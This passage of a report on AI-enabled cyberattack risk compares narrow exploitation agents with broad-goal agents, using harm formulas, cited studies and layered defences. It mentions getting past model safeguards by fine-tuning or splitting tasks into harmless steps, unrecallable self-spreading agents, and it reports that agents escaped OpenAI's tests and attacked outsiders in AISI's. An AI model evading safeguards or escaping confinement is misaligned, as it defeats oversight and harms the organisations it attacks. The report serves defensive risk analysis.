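| Harm per success | $5,000 | $10 billion |
| Expected harm | $500,000 | $200 million |
| Most likely result | About 100 victims | No loss at all |

In the narrow example, the average describes a typical result. If the attempts are independent, there will be between 80 and 120 victims about 95% of the time, and the harm will be between $400,000 and $600,000. Real attempts aren't quite independent, because they may all rely on the same flaw and one patch could stop most of them. Even so, an insurer who had seen a few such campaigns could estimate the cost of the next one fairly well.

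In the broad example, the harm is zero in 98% of years and $10 billion in nearly all the others, and it never equals the $200 million average. A government that set aside $200 million a year would usually not need the money and would have far too little when a loss came.

We also learn much less from experience about the broad-goal agents. At the estimated risk, there is an 82% chance of ten years in a row without a loss, and by then many people would think the danger imaginary. If each agent's chance of success were really 1 in 100, there would still be an 82% chance of a single year without a loss. One such year therefore does little to distinguish an expected loss of $200 million from one of $2 billion.

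The size of the loss is just as uncertain. If one in ten successful attacks cost $100 billion instead of $10 billion, the expected harm would nearly double, to $380 million a year, because of an event with a 1 in 500 annual chance. Statisticians call such a distribution fat-tailed, meaning that rare, extreme outcomes account for much of the average. For a government deciding how much protection to buy, the probability of a loss above a given size is more useful, such as the 2% chance each year of losing at least $10 billion in the original example, but it is no easier to estimate.

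For the narrow agent, the largest unknowns are how many campaigns criminals run and what each break-in eventually costs, though researchers can measure how often the agents get in. For the broad-goal agent, nobody has data on the chance of success or the size of the loss, and the errors in the two estimates multiply. If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the expected harm could be anywhere from $2 million to $20 billion. With the original figures, 400 narrow campaigns would do as much expected harm as the 20 broad-goal agents, so the formula alone can't show which design is worse.

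### Estimates from experts and simulated experts

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to nine kinds of attack, from an amateur's phishing emails to espionage by a leading state. Researchers at SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk management, led the project. For each kind of attack, the team estimated the four factors assuming AI gives attackers no useful help, then estimated how each would change if attackers had a model that could solve hacking tasks of a given difficulty. A simulation drew many combinations of values from these estimates to produce a range for the total harm.

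The researchers calculate the chance of a successful attack by multiplying the chances of success at each step. In one scenario, a ransomware gang of about ten people attacks companies with 75 to 250 employees. Without AI, the gang gets in 60% of the time. If each previous step has worked, it has a 50% chance of running its code, 70% of gaining higher privileges, 65% of moving through the network and 80% of deploying the ransomware. Its overall chance of success is about 11%. If AI improved each figure by a tenth, so that 60% became 66% and so on, the overall chance would rise to nearly 18%. Small improvements at every step can therefore increase the risk more than a large improvement at one step.

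The estimated risk was higher with the AI of late 2025 than without it in seven of the nine scenarios. None of the four factors accounted for most of the increase in every scenario, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The finding about attempts looks doubtful after the PaperCut campaign, in which one attacker used hundreds of agents at once.

The estimates are weakly supported. Murray and colleagues approached 43 security experts, and the nine who agreed to take part estimated only the ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five experts. Both groups estimated the ransomware scenario, and the human experts thought AI increased the risk far more than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as much. The two groups mostly agreed about probabilities but disagreed about quantities,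 such as the number of attackers. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

In the two remaining scenarios, AI appeared to lower the risk, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But the experts also gave narrower ranges than their starting ones. This cut out the rare large values and lowered the average, even though the attacks were no safer. The same error would distort an estimate for a broad-goal agent even more, because nearly all the expected harm comes from rare large values.

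The method is also hard to apply to broad-goal agents because it measures how much AI raises an existing risk. If nobody has ever carried out a certain kind of attack, the starting number of attackers is zero, and multiplying it still gives zero. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers attacking a uranium plant, where they would have to estimate the number of attackers with no past attacks to guide them.

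For narrow agents, the last factor is the hardest to estimate. An attacker who sells access causes the victim little direct loss beyond the cleanup. The larger loss comes when a buyer uses the access, perhaps for ransomware, and Murray and colleagues had to make rough assumptions about how often that happens. They suggest that future work join the models, so that the output of a scenario about selling access feeds into one about ransomware. That would suit the PaperCut campaign, where investigators could not tell what the attacker intended to do with the access.

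### What an attack costs and earns

Attackers care more about cost and profit than about harm. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue that the main danger is that AI will make stages of an attack that used to take rare skill or months of work much cheaper. The team, at Google DeepMind, analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, chose seven typical kinds of attack, and looked for bottlenecks, the stages that give attackers the most trouble. They propose tracking these costs the way economists track inflation, with a basket of typical attacks that testers would price again as models improve.

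The sharp fall in costs could raise the harm even if models became no more skilful. At $2 an attempt, $20,000 buys 10,000 attempts, and at 20 cents it buys 100,000. If the success rate and the harm per victim stayed the same, the total harm would be ten times larger. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that tests of AI concentrated on exploiting flaws and often overlooked studying a target, evading detection and staying inside a network. A broad-goal agent relies on those stages more than a narrow one does, so the tests are probably less informative about the broad-goal design, whose risk is also less certain.

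Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, write the attacker's side as a formula of its own:

*value of an attack = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit*

Suppose the criminal in the narrow example earns $500 from each success, another invented figure. The campaign brings in $50,000, for a profit of $30,000. It would lose money if the success rate fell below 0.4% or if an attempt cost more than $5. Defenders can therefore discourage this criminal without stopping every attack, but the same approach doesn't work on a saboteur, who doesn't need a profit.

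Carlini and colleagues argue that attackers have so far been able to attack millions of people in the same crude way or put a lot of work into one target, such as a bank, but could not afford to study each of a million victims. Attackers also ignored most obscure software, because an exploit for a program with 10,000 users costs less than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times less. If a model finds simple flaws cheaply, these small programs become worth attacking, including any that the water company uses.

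A model can also tailor the extortion. The researchers tested language models on half a million emails from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. A model found more than 600 passwords, and over 95% of the items it flagged were correct. A standard scanning tool found a little over 300, with just under 70% correct. The model cost between $60 and $100 to run, against $1.50 for the tool, so using it made sense only if the extra passwords were worth the difference. In a separate search, a model found evidence that an executive was having an affair with another employee, which a criminal could use for blackmail.

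An agent that reads each victim's files and decides how to extort money must make some of the same judgements as a broad-goal agent, even though its operator has set its purpose. Criminals who want more money from each victim therefore have a reason to broaden a narrow agent's job.

### The two designs side by side

Public cases support much of the narrow column below, but most of the broad column is inference.

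| | Narrow exploitation agent | Broad-goal agent |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | High, since criminals and governments already use such agents | Lower for now, since no public case shows an agent with a malicious goal choosing its own victim and completing the harm |
| Scale | Hundreds or thousands of victims, with losses limited by what the operator can do with the access | Anything from no damage to the disruption of a whole sector |
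| Worst case | Losses like NotPetya's, if the operator wants destruction or the agent spreads by itself | Long-lasting damage to infrastructure by an agent that nobody can recall |
| Speed of spread | Seconds to hours once an exploit works | Probably days to months, because the agent has to study its targets |
| Attribution | Easier when the operator sells the access or collects money | Harder, because the operator has less contact with the agent |
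| Deterrence | Works on the operator, if the police can reach them | Works on the operator only before release, if they can't recall the agent |
| Early signs | Bursts of scans and failed sign-ins soon after a patch | Unexplained use of models and computing power, and patient study of one organisation |

Attribution may change more than the table suggests. The office hours worked by GTG-1002's operators helped Anthropic attribute that campaign, but an agent that runs for months without its operator has no such schedule to observe. Its choice of victims may still suggest who is responsible, but a broad goal such as economic damage would suit many governments and gangs.

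Deterrence depends on attribution and on the operator having something to lose. The threat of prison does little to deter an operator who stays anonymous, as exploit_agent's operator has. Fear of retaliation probably makes states more cautious than criminals, but once a state has released an agent it can't recall, threatening that state no longer protects anyone from it.

### Delaying attackers' access to strong models

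Ee and colleagues sort defences against HACCAs into four layers, which are delay, defend, detect and disrupt. They consider many of the measures untested against agents that capable. The layers also apply to today's agents, but they don't work equally well against both designs.

Some measures delay attackers' access to strong models. One is to limit how much data may leave a data centre. The weights of the strongest models can run to terabytes, so such a limit could stretch a theft from days to months. The scaffold is far smaller, so it is harder to protect. Another measure is to give everyone the low-risk abilities, vetted users the riskier ones, and only a few trusted defenders the most dangerous. OpenAI did something similar with Astra.

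Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue that such limits fail once people can download capable models. An attacker with the weights can run a model without filters or monitoring and weaken its safety training with a little further training. Attackers can also hide their purpose from a guarded model by splitting a job into harmless-looking steps, as GTG-1002 did.

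The remaining delay depends on how far downloadable (open-weight) models trail the best commercial ones at hacking. The gap varies with the task. In the Palisade experiments, one Qwen model broke in nearly as often as the newest commercial models, but no Qwen model set up a working copy even half as often as Claude Opus 4.6. In Frenos's test of attack planning, the best open-weight model did less than half as well as the leading commercial ones.

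These tests do not measure the lag in months, but Peter Haigh of the NCSC forecasts an unfiltered equivalent to Astra during 2027, which implies a lag of about 4 to 16 months. AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks models can handle doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, open models would by then be limited to tasks about a tenth to a little over half as long as those the best commercial models could handle. This range is wide and depends on one official's forecast and a trend that may not hold.

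Delaying attackers by limiting access to models works least well against a narrow agent that exploits published flaws, since the PaperCut attacker managed with a DeepSeek model. It should work better against a broad-goal agent aimed at well-defended targets, which needs abilities that downloadable models may still lack. Even then, the delay helps only if defenders use the time to prepare.

### Defending the targets

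Patching removes the flaws that agents like exploit_agent depend on, but it is slow. In industry figures that Ee and colleagues cite, organisations took 55 days to fix half of their critical flaws that attackers were already exploiting, while attackers took an average of five days to exploit a newly disclosed flaw. If organisations patched at a steady rate, about 94% of the vulnerable systems would still be unpatched after five days. Some delays are hard to avoid. A hospital, for example, can't switch off its medical systems whenever a patch comes out.

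AI can speed up the earlier steps. In 2025, the US defence research agency DARPA ran a contest in which automated systems searched 54 million lines of code for flaws that the organisers had planted. The systems found 86% of the flaws and patched 68%, at an average cost of $152 a task. But the contest didn't test whether a water company would install the patches. Ee and colleagues want governments to pay for tools that check whether a patch will break old equipment, because the organisations that most need these tools have little money to attract sellers.

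Patching is less effective against a broad-goal agent because the agent isn't limited to one flaw. If the water company fixes its website, the agent may try a stolen password or go through a supplier, much as OpenAI's agents moved from route to route in July.

Measures that limit the damage after a break-in can help regardless of who the attacker is or how they got in. Backups that an intruder can't reach would reduce the harm from ransomware, and separate networks and manual controls for the pumps would reduce the harm from sabotage. These measures lower the harm per success, which has the fattest tail of any factor in the formula, so they are probably worth more against a broad-goal agent than any further reduction in the number of flaws.

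### Detecting an attack under way

Today's narrow agents are noisy, but they often finish before anyone reads the alert. Ee and colleagues suggest recognising them sooner by watching for sequences of behaviour, such as how an agent reacts when its first approach fails and how it checks that it has gained access.

Decoys may be more effective. In one cited experiment, AI attackers spent about 90% of their commands on decoy resources. Decoys raise an alarm and also waste the attacker's money, which matters to a criminal whose campaign becomes unprofitable at $5 an attempt. A saboteur with a large budget could afford the waste, and more capable agents may get better at recognising decoys.

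A broad-goal agent that works slowly gives defenders more time, but it may also be harder to recognise, since it doesn't have to try thousands of entry points. The company that provides its model is better placed to recognise it, because the agent's harmful aim passes through the provider's systems, as it did through Symantec's decoy. A narrow agent's requests look much more like ordinary security testing. The provider loses its advantage when the attacker runs the model on their own hardware.

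### Disrupting the agent and its supplies

Closing an account or seizing a server can stop either design while the agent depends on its operator. This may achieve little against a narrow agent, because the operator can easily start again and, as with GTG-1002, may keep the access already gained. A shutdown does more damage to a broad-goal agent that has spent months studying a network, unless the agent has left copies or backups elsewhere.

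Checks on computing power and payments matter most for an agent that has to support itself. Cloud companies mostly check that a customer's payment works. Ee and colleagues propose that these companies check identity more strictly, and that only registered agents be allowed to make large payments or turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money. A narrow agent needs little computing power of its own and its operator handles the money, so these checks would catch it only if the operator also had to pass them. Criminals who steal access to other people's models avoid the checks, as the operators of the agent Symantec captured planned to do. Inexpensive spending limits on companies' own model accounts would help against such theft.

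Some measures exploit the agent's own weaknesses. For example, defenders could plant text that confuses a model or makes it abandon its task. Ee and colleagues consider this unlikely to work, since the best such tricks take hundreds or thousands of attempts against the same model, and a defender may encounter an agent only once. It becomes more practical if the agent runs on a downloadable model that defenders can identify, because they can then practise on their own copy.

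An agent is much harder to shut down once it has spread to other people's machines. Internet providers could cut off infected networks, and police could seek court orders to remove the software, as American authorities have done with ordinary malware. Both take longer across borders. If the agent hid its servers behind Tor, one researcher has estimated that a defender would have to spend about $80,000 a month for a 90% chance of locating a given server within a month. Researchers have also considered switching off large parts of the internet, but that could do more damage than the attack. These problems apply equally to a narrow agent that copies itself.

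### Whether AI favours attack or defence

Zhuo and colleagues argue that AI agents will help attackers more than defenders, at least while defenders keep using their present methods. An attacker can fail thousands of times and still profit, so an unreliable agent is good enough. Carlini and colleagues likewise argue that if 10% of attempted exploits fail because the model imagined a flaw, the attacker loses only 10% of the value. A defender's mistakes do more damage, since a single missed flaw may leave a way in. Defenders also have to protect every system they own, which could make constant AI checks too expensive for many of them.

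AI may favour defenders because a software maker can run a strong model on its own program before release, when no attacker has seen the code, and one fix then protects every customer who installs it. OpenAI's restriction of GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers gives defenders a similar head start. If a well-maintained program has a limited number of serious flaws, finding them faster should eventually leave fewer for attackers. Ee and colleagues also mention formal verification, which proves mathematically that software has certain properties. It is expensive now, but AI might make it affordable.

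People disagree partly because they have different victims in mind. A browser maker can send a fix to hundreds of millions of people within days of finding a flaw. The water company may run a program whose maker has gone out of business, on equipment it can't easily restart. AI will probably help the browser maker more than the people attacking it, provided the maker gets access to strong models first. Better tools for finding flaws may even make things worse for the water company, because attackers learn of flaws that nobody will fix. Ee and colleagues expect attackers to have the advantage at first, especially against organisations like this one, and think defenders may gain it later.

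Existing risk estimates can't settle the dispute, because Murray and colleagues left out how defenders would react. They expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders, which was part of their reason for the omission, so their results depend on one side's view. Including defenders would mean estimating how quickly hospitals and utilities install patches that AI helped to write, which is much harder to measure than a model's score on a hacking test.

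Zhuo and colleagues propose that defenders build their own hacking agents, confine them to audited cyber ranges and use the findings to train other agents that can only defend. But in 2026, agents escaped from OpenAI's tests and agents in AISI's tests attacked outsiders, so a cyber range may not confine an agent that is good at breaking out. Someone could also steal the hacking agent, as happened with the NSA's tools. Both risks are reasons for much stricter isolation than either organisation had that July. However, criminals already have capable hacking agents, and defenders would still face them if they built none of their own.
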